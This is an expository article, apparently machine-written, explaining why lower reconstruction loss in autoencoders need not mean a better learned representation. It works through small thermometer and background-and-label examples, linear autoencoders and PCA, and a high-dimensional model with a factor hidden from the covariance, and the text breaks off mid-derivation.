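# Reconstruction loss and representation quality in autoencoders: why a lower error need not mean a better representation

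## What an autoencoder learns and how it is judged

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it. Its encoder, f, turns an input x into a code, a list of numbers that is usually shorter than x. Its decoder, g, turns the code into a reconstruction, which has the same form as x. Training adjusts both parts until the reconstructions are close to the inputs. The data needs no labels because each input serves as its own target.

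Most users care little about the reconstructions. They keep the encoder, drop the decoder, and use the code (also called the representation) in place of the raw input for a later task. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) describes a shift in the typical later task, from compression and visualization in the older literature to prediction from few labels today. The training loss, however, still measures reconstruction error. A model that reconstructs unseen data more accurately often has a better code too, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

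### A small example

Two thermometers hang on a garden wall, one on the south face and one on the north. Each input is a pair of readings, south first, in degrees above or below the yearly average. The four training pairs are (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) and (−4, −2).

Suppose the code may hold only one number. A code with fewer numbers than the input forms a bottleneck, so the autoencoder has to discard some information. One possible encoder f takes the average of the two readings, and its decoder g repeats that average for both faces. The input (4, 2) then has the code 3 and the reconstruction (3, 3), which is off by one degree for each reading. The squared error is the sum of the squared differences, 1 + 1 = 2. The other three inputs also have a squared error of 2, so the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖² over the data, is 2.

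Another encoder could compute half the difference between the faces, south minus north, and its decoder could output that number for the south face and its negative for the north. The input (4, 2) then has the code 1 and the reconstruction (1, −1). The error is 9 + 9 = 18, again the same for all four inputs.

Both figures are training losses, because they come from the data the model learned from. The test loss is the same quantity on data kept out of training. A thought experiment in the textbook chapter *Autoencoders* shows why the distinction matters. A very powerful encoder could number the training examples, and the decoder could look each one up. In the wall example, the codes 1 to 4 would bring the training loss to zero. This lookup does poorly on a new, warmer day with readings (6, 4). The closest stored pair is (4, 2), which gives an error of 8, while the average code gives (5, 5)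 and an error of 2, as before. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) defines good generalization for an autoencoder as low reconstruction error on test examples, which rules out the lookup table but sets no requirement for the code.

The numbers 2 and 18 come from the covariance matrix of the thermometer readings. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Both thermometers have mean zero and variance (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means. Here it is (8 + 8 + 8 + 8)/4 = 8, which is positive because the two faces are warm together and cold together. The covariance matrix is the table of these figures, with rows (10, 8) and (8, 10). Multiplying an eigenvector by its matrix can change its length but not its direction. This matrix takes (1, 1) to (18, 18) and (1, −1) to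 (2, −2), so both are eigenvectors. The factors 18 and 2 are the variances of the data along those two directions, and they add up to the total variance of 20.

So the average code keeps the direction with variance 18 and loses the one with variance 2. Its explained variance, the share of total variance that the reconstruction captures, is 90%, compared with 10% for the difference code. Squared error is lower when a code keeps more variance, so an autoencoder without nonlinearities keeps the same high-variance directions as principal component analysis (PCA).

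### Ways of judging a code

Suppose the code will be used to tell which face of the wall is warmer. The average code can't be used for this, because (4, 2) and (2, 4) both have the code 3. The sign of the difference code shows which face is warmer, even though that code's loss is nine times as high. If the task were to tell whether the day is warm or cold, the average code would be useful and the difference code would not.

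In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) define a good representation as one that helps a system do well on the tasks of interest. Quality in this sense depends on the purpose, and researchers measure it in several ways.

When researchers know how the data arose, they can check whether the code exposes a latent factor, a hidden variable that took part in generating the data. For a single direction, the usual measure is the overlap, the absolute cosine similarity between the encoder's weight vector w and the true direction v, or |w·v| / (‖w‖‖v‖). It runs from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for vectors along the same line. The code that averages the two faces gives them equal weight, so its overlap with the difference direction (1, −1) is 0. An encoder that copied only the south thermometer would have an overlap of about 0.71 with that direction.

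A code with several units needs a score for the whole set, and the choice of score determines what counts as recovering the factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a common choice, pairs each factor with a single code unit and averages the correlations. R² measures how much of the factors' variance a linear regression on the whole code can explain. In the wall example, suppose the factors are the average and half-difference of the two readings, and the code is the raw readings. R² is 1 because sums and differences of the readings recover both factors, but MCC is only about 0.63 because each reading mixes the two.

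These scores can also mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested them on artificial codes whose relation to the factors was fixed in advance. MCC approached 1 for thoroughly mixed codes when the factors were strongly correlated, and it reached 0.83 for a code of pure noise with half as many units as there were samples. It also stayed at 1 when the code dropped some factors, as long as the rest were intact. R² was the most robust of the scores tested, though by design it cannot distinguish a mixed code from one with a separate unit for each factor.

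Even the list of true factors can depend on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so only two of the four vary freely. It is defensible to describe the circuit with a code for all four or with one for just temperature and current, and we can't choose between them from the code alone.

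With real data the factors are usually unknown, but labels may exist. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict those labels from the code while the encoder stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to measure how easily a simple classifier can extract information, rather than whether the information is present. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would alert a person to the danger. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, even though later layers cannot add information about the image.

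The most direct measure of a representation's quality is performance on a downstream task that wasn't used to train the autoencoder. Esser and colleagues give a small example with points on two intersecting discs in three dimensions. A method learned a two-number code from unlabeled points, and a linear classifier then learned from 15 labeled points to predict which disc a point came from. With kernel PCA, a nonlinear relative of PCA, performance did not improve as the number of unlabeled points grew from 10 to 1,000. It kept improving with a method that instead learned to give similar codes to altered copies of the same point.

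For image models, researchers often go further and fine-tune the encoder, retraining it with the task's labels. This can change how models rank. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports that accuracy under a linear probe and accuracy after fine-tuning are largely uncorrelated. A claim that one code is better than another therefore needs to include the task and how the code is used.

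### Why the loss cannot settle the matter

There is a general reason why no refinement of the reconstruction loss would close this gap. The loss depends only on the composed map from input to reconstruction, g(f(x)). Take any invertible function h, apply it to the code, and let the decoder undo it before doing what it did before:

g(f(x)) = (g∘h⁻¹)(h(f(x)))

Every reconstruction is unchanged, and so are the training and test losses, on any data. But the code is now h(f(x)), which may be very different from f(x).

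An example with two numbers per input shows the damage. Suppose the code for the wall is the average and half-difference of its two readings. The decoder recovers the readings by adding and subtracting these, so the loss is zero. If h then flips the sign of the second code number whenever the first is negative, the decoder can flip it back, and the loss is still zero.

| Readings (south, north) | Original code | Flipped code | South face warmer? |
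|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | yes |
| (2, 4) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | no |
| (−2, −4) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | yes |
| (−4, −2) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | no |

In the original code, the sign of the second number gives the answer to the question, so a linear probe classifies all four days correctly. In the flipped code, the two "yes" days sit at opposite corners of a rectangle and the two "no" days at the other corners. No straight line separates them, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four days correctly. The flipped code is bad only for this question. Its second number shows which face is further from its yearly average, so it would be the better code for somebody who wanted to know that.

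Vincent and colleagues show that minimizing reconstruction error amounts to maximizing a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the input. But applying an invertible h to the code leaves mutual information unchanged too, so it can't be used to distinguish the two codes either. They conclude that retaining information is not enough and that a further constraint is needed to separate useful information from noise.

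An invertible change can also make a code more useful. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that one can run backwards from its last hidden layer to the original pixels. A linear layer can still use the features in that last hidden layer to classify photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled images. These features contain the same information as the pixels, so they are more useful only because the information is arranged differently.

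The argument holds only if the decoder can compute g∘h⁻¹. A linear decoder can undo a linear mixing of the code but not the sign flip above. Penalties on the code, such as one that pushes most units to zero, also rule out many choices of h, because h can change the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Since the reconstruction loss is the same for equally accurate codes, in practice the architecture, the penalties and the course of training all help determine which of them a model learns.

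### Three different claims

It is easy to run together three statements about loss and quality that differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that representations can differ in quality even when the loss is equal. The invariance just described proves this for any autoencoder with a flexible enough decoder. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) makes this kind of claim when it warns that reconstruction does not guarantee a code that suffices for prediction or identifies the underlying variables.

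A lower loss can even accompany worse quality. If the original two-number code for the wall has a slightly faulty decoder that shrinks every reconstruction by a tenth, its loss rises from 0 to 0.2. The flipped code, with its perfect decoder, then has the lower loss, but it is still the worse code for telling which face is warmer. Choosing between the two models by loss would therefore pick the wrong one. The loss isn't biased towards the flipped code here, since the two losses would be equal again if the decoder were repaired.

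Minimizing the loss can even favor the worse code. When a linear autoencoder's code is a single number, the lowest possible loss on the wall is 2, and the average code attains it. Successful training therefore moves the model towards a code that does not record which face is warmer. More data or a better optimizer would only make this outcome more reliable. Fixing this requires a different objective or a different restriction on the model. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) analyze a less artificial case, in which the model with the lower test loss fails to learn a latent factor that the competing models learn.

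### Why validation loss remains in use

Practitioners know much of this, and their reporting reflects it. Conde Mendes and colleagues observe that researchers rarely assess a finished representation by its reconstruction loss and instead use probes and downstream tasks. During development, though, researchers still watch the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out data. They use it for early stopping (ending training when this loss stops falling) and model selection (choosing among sizes and settings).

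Researchers use validation loss partly because it needs no labels and little extra computing. A downstream evaluation needs labels, and fine-tuning a large model on several tasks for every candidate setting takes a lot of computing. Validation loss is also good at detecting overfitting, which is how the lookup table fails. Where reconstruction is itself the goal, as in removing noise from images, the loss is a good measure of performance. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026), a held-out loss computed without clean images closely follows the true test error.

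There is also direct evidence that validation loss can track representation quality. In *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained many image models, with 49 million to about a billion parameters, to fill in hidden parts of pictures, then fine-tuned them on five tasks. Models with lower validation loss tended to do better on all five, with correlations between loss and performance from −0.54 to −0.91. Training loss was a much poorer guide. Among the overfitted models, those with lower training loss tended to do worse.

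In the same experiments, Xie and colleagues kept the encoder's design and replaced a linear decoder with larger ones. The validation loss rose from 0.47 to 0.50, but accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at 84.4% to 84.5%. They suspect that the overfitting occurred in the larger decoder rather than in the encoder. Whatever the cause, when two autoencoders have different decoders, a difference in their loss may come entirely from the decoders, which the user will discard.

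Outside image reconstruction, the evidence is mixed. Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, found that the training objective of speech models correlated poorly with later performance, and that simple measurements of the codes, such as how well they cluster, correlated better. *LeJEPA* (2025), however, reports a correlation of nearly 99% between its training loss, suitably rescaled, and downstream accuracy. Its loss compares the codes directly, with no decoder to undo a change in them, so most ways of scrambling the codes would change the loss.

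## The linear autoencoder and principal component analysis

In a linear autoencoder, the encoder and the decoder each only multiply by a matrix. The encoder W₁ turns an input x of d numbers into a code W₁x of K numbers, and the decoder W₂ turns the code into a reconstruction W₂W₁x, also of d numbers. Constant terms would only subtract the mean of the data and add it back, so it is simplest to assume that the mean is zero. The model is too simple for most modern uses, but algebra gives the exact code that minimizes its loss, and so shows exactly which properties of a code lower the loss.

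### Why the code keeps the directions of largest variance

When the decoder is fixed, every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the K columns of W₂, so all reconstructions lie in a subspace S with at most K dimensions. The point of S closest to x is the orthogonal projection Px, where P is the matrix that projects onto S. A linear encoder can always produce a code that decodes to Px. When the columns of W₂ are independent, that encoder is W₁ = (W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹W₂ᵀ, as Baldi and Hornik (1989) show in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*. Finding the best linear autoencoder therefore reduces to choosing S.

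The projection Px and the remainder x − Px are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖x − Px‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖Px‖². The average loss over the data is therefore the total variance minus the variance inside S.

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix show how much variance that is. Call them u₁, u₂, …, u_d, each of length 1, and order them so that their variances σ₁², σ₂², …, σ_d² run from largest to smallest. The data are uncorrelated along these directions, so their contributions simply add up. Let αₖ² = ‖Puₖ‖² be the share of uₖ that lies in S. It is 1 if S contains uₖ and 0 if S is perpendicular to it. The variance inside S is then the sum of σₖ²αₖ², and

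loss = Σₖ σₖ²(1 − αₖ²)

For the thermometers on the garden wall, the variances are 18 along the average direction and 2 along the difference direction. A code that copies only the south thermometer has a share of one half in each direction, so the formula gives 18 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 10, which is the variance of the north thermometer's reading that the code leaves out.

With a single code unit, αₖ is the overlap between the learned direction and uₖ. The loss therefore measures how well the code recovers each direction, weighted by that direction's variance.

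No share can exceed 1, and the shares add up to the dimension of S, which is at most K. Suppose the variances are 5, 3 and 1, and K is 2. Shares of 1, 1 and 0 leave a loss of 1. Moving half a share from the middle direction to the smallest one raises the loss to 2. In general, moving any share from a larger variance to a smaller one raises the loss, so the minimum has a share of 1 for the K largest variances and 0 for the others. The best S is therefore the top-K eigenspace of the covariance matrix, which is the subspace PCA keeps, and the remaining loss is the sum of the variances left out. If the variances in places K and K + 1 are equal, more than one subspace gives this minimum loss.

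Eckart and Young proved the equivalent statement about matrices in 1936, that the closest rank-K approximation to a table of data keeps its K largest singular values. Bourlard and Kamp (1988) brought this result to neural networks in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*. They showed that a nonlinearity in the hidden units cannot lower the loss if the decoder is linear. This follows from the argument about S, since the reconstruction has to lie in S whatever the encoder computes, and no point of S is closer to x than Px.

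Baldi and Hornik point out that the error on an unseen input depends only on its distance from S. The formula for the loss therefore also holds for test data, as long as it uses the variances and eigenvectors of that data.

### A label that the code drops

Suppose each input has two independent parts, a background b and a label y. The background is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 9. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The covariance matrix has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors lie along the two axes.

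An autoencoder with one code unit has a loss of 1 if it keeps the background and 9 if it keeps the label. The background is independent of the label, so a classifier given only the background code is right half the time. A classifier given the label code can predict every label correctly.

Other codes mix the two parts. If the encoder and decoder share a unit-length weight vector whose overlap with the label axis is α, the loss is 9α² + (1 − α²) = 1 + 8α².

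| Overlap with the label axis | Loss | Labels a linear probe gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.71 | 5 | 63% |
| 0.95 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 0.99 | 8.8 | 99% |
| 1 | 9 | 100% |

Every gain in accuracy comes with a higher loss, so the code with the lowest test loss is the worst one for this task. Fitting a separate decoder to each encoder would reduce the losses in the middle rows (to 1.8 for an overlap of 0.71) but would not change the order.

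A second code unit solves the problem here because the code can then represent both parts. Data with many sources of variation may require far more units. If 20 independent nuisance directions each have a variance above 1, the label ranks 21st in variance, and the best linear autoencoder drops it completely until the code has 21 units.

This can happen even when the classes overlap. Esser and colleagues describe two classes centered at −1 and +1 on one axis, with a variance of 1 within each class. On the second axis, both classes have mean zero and variance 3. The total variance along the first axis is 2, so a one-unit linear autoencoder keeps the second axis, where the classes look identical. A classifier using the first axis would be right 84% of the time.

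Pooling several groups can also hide the structure within them. Esser and colleagues plotted two measurements for three penguin species, and the main direction of the pooled data differed from that within each species. They also generated noisy points along two parallel lines and used an autoencoder to compress each point to a one-number code. A clustering algorithm could not recover the two lines from these codes, but it did better with codes from a model that learns a separate autoencoder for each cluster.

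### Changing the scale of the data

If we multiply the label coordinate by 4, it takes the values +4 and −4. Its variance rises to 16, while the background's stays at 9. Keeping the background then gives a loss of 16, and keeping the label gives a loss of 9. PCA therefore keeps the label, and the code with the lowest loss is also the best one for the classifier.

The inputs contain the same information as before, since dividing by 4 restores the original data. Multiplying by any factor above 3 would have had the same effect. In practice, such a factor can come from an arbitrary choice of units. For example, recording a length in centimeters instead of meters multiplies its variance by 10,000.

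Rescaling a coordinate has the same effect as changing its weight in the loss. For example, multiplying the label by 4 is equivalent to keeping the data unchanged and weighting the label's squared error by 16. Weighting all coordinates equally is therefore a choice, deliberate or not, about which errors matter.

A common precaution is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, both variances then become 1, and every one-unit code that projects onto a direction has a loss of 1. More generally, if all d variances are 1, the loss is d − K for every K-dimensional subspace. A code that keeps the background therefore now has the same loss as one that keeps the label.

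If labels are available, the training objective can include them. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, analyze a linear code trained on the label-prediction error plus β times the reconstruction error. As β grows from zero, the solution moves from ordinary least-squares prediction to PCA. The choice of β matters unless the K most important directions for reconstruction and for prediction span the same subspace.

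In the original background-and-label data, a one-unit code that keeps the background has a loss of 1 + β on this combined objective, and one that keeps the label has a loss of 9β. No mixed code has a lower loss than both, so the best code switches abruptly from the label to the background when β passes 1/8. Even a modest weight on reconstruction therefore removes the label from the code. Balestriero and LeCun use the same theory to explain why, for photographs too, a code that is good for reconstruction can be poor for object recognition.

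### How training gets there

The derivation identifies the best code but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and on many problems it can stop at a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. Baldi and Hornik proved that a linear autoencoder has no such local minima. Every point where the gradient is zero is either the global minimum or a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions.

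Each choice of K eigenvectors other than the top K gives a saddle. In the background-and-label data with one code unit, the code that keeps the label perfectly is better for classification, but it is a saddle with a loss of 9. Gradient descent that started exactly there would stay, because the gradient is zero. But if the weights contained even a trace of the background, that trace would grow until it replaced the label, and the loss would fall from 9 to 1.

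Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, count the ways to lower the loss from each saddle, one for every pair of a kept direction and a left-out direction with more variance. With four directions and two units, a code that keeps the two directions with the least variance has four ways to lower the loss, while a code that keeps those with the largest and third-largest variance has only one. Baldi had noted earlier that saddles with a low loss should be harder to leave because they have fewer such ways, though he thought that only simulations could show how much this matters in practice.

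Even when the code has room for every direction, training learns those with large variance first. Give the background-and-label autoencoder two units, and let each start with small weights along one axis. For an axis with variance σ², let p be the encoder weight times the decoder weight, which is the fraction of that coordinate that the reconstruction restores. This axis contributes σ²(1 − p)² to the loss. The gradient for each weight is proportional to σ² and to the other weight. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are very small, p follows

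dp/dt = 4σ²p(1 − p)

While p is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 4σ², which is 36 for the background and 4 for the label. If p starts at 0.0001, it reaches one half at time 0.26 for the background and at time 2.3 for the label, about nine times as long. When the autoencoder has learned half of the background, p for the label is only about 0.0003.

The loss therefore falls quickly from 10 to about 1 and then barely moves, so that at time 1 it is still 0.99. It drops to zero only later, when the autoencoder learns the label. A user who mistook the plateau for convergence and stopped training would get a code that holds almost only the background, even though the second unit had room for the label. In this example, further training lowers the loss and improves the code, but the plateau offers little sign that the autoencoder has yet to learn the label.

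This calculation assumes restricted starting weights. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, note that earlier exact solutions for linear networks also needed restricted starting conditions. The order of learning seems to hold more widely, though. When Balestriero and LeCun trained convolutional and fully connected nonlinear autoencoders on images, the reconstructions captured the high-variance directions first and the low-variance directions last.

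### What the loss leaves open

Even when a linear autoencoder finds the right subspace, the role of each code unit is not fixed, because the decoder can undo any invertible matrix M that mixes the units. Baldi and Hornik expected training to mix the units in a way that looks random. They thought this was why earlier experimenters had found that the hidden units contributed equally and had missed the connection with PCA.

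Such mixing does little harm to a linear probe, because different weights can undo it. But it makes individual units harder to interpret, since each may contain a bit of every factor.

Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which removes some of this freedom. Kunin and colleagues started from a puzzling theorem in a 2018 paper by Plaut, which stated that one can recover the individual principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder. This should be impossible if M can be anything. The discrepancy arose because the code for Plaut's experiments added λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. Plaut retracted the theorem, and Kunin and colleagues proved what the penalty does.

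For a single direction with encoder weight a and decoder weight b, the cost is σ²(1 − ab)² + λ(a² + b²). For a given product p = ab, the penalty is smallest when a and b are equal, when it is 2λp. The cost is then lowest at p = 1 − λ/σ², or at zero if λ is larger than σ². With many directions, the penalty likewise makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder. It also limits M to rotations and reflections, because any other mixing makes the weights larger. A singular value decomposition of the decoder then gives the principal directions. When Kunin and colleagues trained nine-unit models on MNIST's handwritten digits, only the decoder trained with this penalty gave directions that matched PCA.

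The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction along every direction and removes directions whose variance is below λ. With λ = 2 and two code units, the best autoencoder for the background-and-label data restores 7/9 of the background and none of the label, leaving one unit unused.

Rotations can still mix the units. Bao and colleagues prevent this by giving each unit a different penalty. A unit with penalty λ that encodes a direction with variance σ² contributes 2λ − λ²/σ² to the lowest possible cost. The total is therefore smallest when each unit encodes one principal direction, and units with lighter penalties encode directions with larger variance.

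The penalized loss for this arrangement can be only slightly lower than for others. With penalties of 0.01 and 0.02 on the background-and-label data, the loss is 0.0596 for the correct arrangement and 0.0599 for the swapped one, while the total variance of the data is 10. Bao and colleagues found that training therefore has two stages. The weights quickly reach the right subspace, then rotate very slowly along a narrow, nearly flat valley in the loss. The problem gets worse as the number of units grows. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, models with many units were still far from the principal directions after 50,000 passes through the data.

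Bao and colleagues describe this difficulty as nearly invisible in the training or validation loss. To address it, they add a rotation of the code to each gradient step. This aligns the units with the principal directions much faster but leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged, so the loss curve alone does not show the improvement.

Aligning the units with the principal directions helps only if those directions correspond to something meaningful in the data. In the example, they correspond to the background and the label because these are uncorrelated and have different variances. If the variances were equal, any pair of perpendicular axes would be an equally valid PCA solution.

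### When the signal has the largest variance

The same formula shows that the loss is a good guide only when the direction of interest is the one with the largest variance. Statisticians study this case with the spiked covariance model, in which each input is x = av + z. Here v is a fixed vector of length 1, called the spike, a is a random strength with mean zero and variance s, and z is noise with variance 1 in every direction. The data have variance 1 + s along the spike and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

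A one-unit linear autoencoder that projects onto a direction with overlap α captures a variance of 1 + sα². The total variance is d + s, so

loss = d − 1 + s(1 − α²)

The term d − 1 is noise that no one-unit linear code can reproduce. The rest of the loss falls steadily as the overlap rises, so with enough test data, a lower test loss always means the autoencoder has found the spike more accurately. Conde Mendes and colleagues observe that nonlinear methods offer little or no advantage in this kind of model.

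The differences in loss may still be tiny. With 2,000 dimensions and s = 1, the loss is 2,000 for a code that misses the spike completely and 1,999 for a perfect one. Suppose the strengths and the noise are normally distributed and each test set has 2,000 inputs. The average squared length of the inputs then varies by about 1.4 from one test set to another, more than the difference of 1 between the two codes' losses. If both codes are tested on the same inputs, most of this variation cancels, and the uncertainty in the difference is about 0.07. Small differences in loss are therefore meaningful here only between models tested on the same data.

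Training has to find the spike from a limited number of inputs, n, and some directions will seem to have a large variance by chance. If every true variance is 1, the largest variance in the sample is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 4 when there are as many inputs as dimensions. PCA can detect the spike only if it stands out from this noise. In the limit of many dimensions, that requires

n/d > 1/s²

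This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, after the three mathematicians who described this kind of transition in 2005. Conde Mendes and colleagues confirm that a linear autoencoder, which performs PCA, starts to detect the spike at this threshold.

| Extra variance along the spike, s | Inputs needed per dimension | Inputs needed for 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
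| 0.5 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |

Below the threshold, the overlap α between the learned direction and the spike shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Above it, the overlap rises gradually, following α² = (1 − d/(ns²)) / (1 + d/(ns)). For s = 1, α is 0.58 with two inputs per dimension and 0.90 with ten.

Training loss is misleading below the threshold, but test loss is not. With s = 0.5 and one training input per dimension, a quarter of what PCA needs, the autoencoder finds a direction that lowers the training loss by about 4 but is almost entirely noise. On new data, this direction lowers the loss by only about 1, no more than a random direction would, whereas the spike would lower it by 1.5. A user who knew the noise level could tell from the test loss that training had not found the spike.

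Test loss and quality no longer agree if the data also contain a nuisance direction with a variance above 1 + s. Given enough data, the single unit will then learn the nuisance, just as it learned the background instead of the label. The agreement also requires the spike to affect the covariance matrix, because the linear autoencoder's loss depends on the data only through that matrix. No amount of training can make the autoencoder learn a factor that doesn't affect the covariance, such as the one that Conde Mendes and colleagues hide in their data.

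## A high-dimensional model with a factor that PCA cannot see

Conde Mendes and colleagues take the spiked covariance model and add a second spike. Each input is

x = λu* + S(νv* + z)

Here u* and v* are fixed directions, which we can treat as perpendicular unit vectors, and z is noise with variance 1 in every direction. The two latent factors, λ and ν, are numbers with mean zero that take new values for each input. The matrix S rescales the data along v* and leaves every other direction unchanged.

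Without the second spike, this would again be the spiked covariance model, with λ as the random strength, and a linear autoencoder with enough data would find u*. Conde Mendes and colleagues choose S and the relation between λ and ν so that the same autoencoder cannot find v*, even though v* affects every input.

### Keeping v* out of the covariance

A spike can leave two kinds of trace in the covariance matrix. The first is extra variance. Without S, the variance along v* would be 1 + E[ν²], where E is the average over inputs, and PCA could detect the extra variance. S divides the coordinate along v* by √(1 + E[ν²]), which reduces its variance to exactly 1, the same as pure noise. This is a form of whitening, which means rescaling data so that its variance is equal in all directions.

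The second trace is a correlation with u*. If inputs with a large λ tended to have a large ν, the leading eigenvector would tilt towards v*. Conde Mendes and colleagues therefore require E[λν] = 0. ν may still depend on λ in any way that leaves no linear correlation.

In their main example, λ has a standard normal distribution, and ν depends only on the size of λ:

| Size of λ | Share of inputs | ν | Average of λ² | Average of λ²ν |
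|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.674 | 50% | −√2 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| Above 0.674 | 50% | +√2 | 1.86 | 2.63 |

The mean of ν is zero and its variance is 2, so S divides the coordinate along v* by √3. The average of λν is zero because λ and −λ are equally likely and come with the same ν. But the average of λ²ν is (2.63 − 0.20)/2, or about 1.21.

A plot of the v* coordinate against the u* coordinate would show a blurred U. Inputs at both ends tend to lie high and inputs in the middle tend to lie low, so the best straight line through them is flat. But the square of the u* coordinate has a covariance of 1.21/√3 ≈ 0.70 with the v* coordinate.

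The covariance matrix has variance 2 along u* and 1 in every other direction, so a one-unit linear autoencoder learns u* and nothing about v*. Training on a finite sample doesn't help it find v*. For data without the u* spike, Conde Mendes and colleagues prove that the leading direction of the sample covariance overlaps with v* by at most about 1/√d, as a random direction would.

### The correlation exponent

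Conde Mendes and colleagues use the correlation exponent k* to measure how deeply the dependence between two factors is hidden. It is the smallest whole number k for which E[λᵏν] is not zero. If k* is 1, the factors have a linear correlation and PCA can find v*. In the main example, k* is 2. If the factors are independent, every E[λᵏν] is zero and k* is infinite. It can also be infinite for dependent factors, for example if ν has the same size as λ but a random sign.

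*Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) introduced the spiked cumulant model. Its inputs come from work by Wang and Lu on independent component analysis, a method for separating independent sources. Cumulants describe a distribution order by order. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, and higher ones capture asymmetry, heavy tails and dependence among three or more variables. The model uses whitening to remove any trace of a spike from the mean and covariance, so neither PCA nor a linear network can detect it.

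In *Sliding down the stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) combined such a hidden spike with a visible one and trained a single neuron to tell the spiked inputs from pure noise. When the two factors were independent, the number of examples the neuron needed to find the hidden spike grew like d³. When the factors had a positive linear correlation, d log² d examples were enough. For d = 1,000 dimensions, leaving out constant factors, that is about 48,000 examples instead of a billion.

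They saw the same effect in a network with 512 hidden units. With independent factors, it began to use the higher-order cumulants only after about a million training steps, following long plateaus. This took about 10,000 steps when the factors were correlated, and the plateaus disappeared. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, also improved smoothly, which suggests that dependent factors are the more realistic assumption. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026), which controls asymmetry and heavy tails separately, also reports that networks learn higher-order statistics progressively during training.

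A linear correlation makes the hidden spike easy to learn, but it also puts that spike into the covariance matrix, where PCA can find it. Conde Mendes and colleagues study the intermediate cases, where k* is at least 2 but finite. In these cases, the visible spike can still help a network learn the hidden one, but it doesn't help PCA find it.

### One nonlinear unit

Their autoencoder has a single code unit with tied weights, meaning that the encoder and the decoder use the same vector w:

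x̂ = wσ(w·x)

The activation σ is a fixed function, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If σ(h) = h, the autoencoder is linear. Tying the weights does not raise the lowest reconstruction error a linear autoencoder can reach, because the best reconstruction is a projection that uses the same direction to encode and decode.

The choice of data matters as much as the choice of network. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) derived exact equations for how similar networks learn from high-dimensional data and found that they learn the leading principal components. It used spiked covariance data, whose only structure is in those components. *Nonlinear autoassociation is not equivalent to PCA* had already argued that nonlinear autoencoders can extract latent factors better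 than linear ones, contrary to a common belief among neural network researchers. The spiked cumulant model makes it possible to prove such an advantage and trace its cause.

Write h for w·x, and let w have length 1. The squared error for one input is then

‖x‖² + σ(h)² − 2hσ(h)

Only the last two terms depend on w. For a linear unit they reduce to −h², so only a larger variance of h lowers the average loss. With ReLU they are −h² when h is positive and zero otherwise, so the average loss is also lower when the values of h are skewed, with a long positive tail.

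Four points show how this leads to v*. Their coordinates along u* and v* are (−2, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1) and (2, 1). As in the main example, the variances are 2 and 1, the covariance is zero, and the two ends lie higher along v* than the middle. We start with w along u*, then tilt it slightly by adding 0.1v* and rescaling it to length 1.

The tilt raises the linear unit's loss from 1 to 1.01 and lowers the ReLU unit's loss from 2 to 1.91. It increases h at both ends. For the linear unit, the decrease in h² at the left end almost exactly offsets the increase at the right end. The ReLU unit outputs zero at the left end, so only the increase at the right end affects its loss. If w had started along −u*, the ReLU unit would output zero at the right end instead, but a tilt towards v* would still lower its loss.

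### How u* pulls the weights towards v*

In the full model, the loss depends on w only through the signed overlaps m_u = w·u* and m_v = w·v*. Conde Mendes and colleagues expand the loss in powers of these overlaps using Hermite polynomials (1, h, h² − 1, h³ − 3h and so on), which are uncorrelated with each other when h is standard normal. Each term multiplies a coefficient from the data by one from the activation.

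Whitening removes the term in m_v², and the lack of correlation removes the one in m_u·m_v. For small overlaps this leaves

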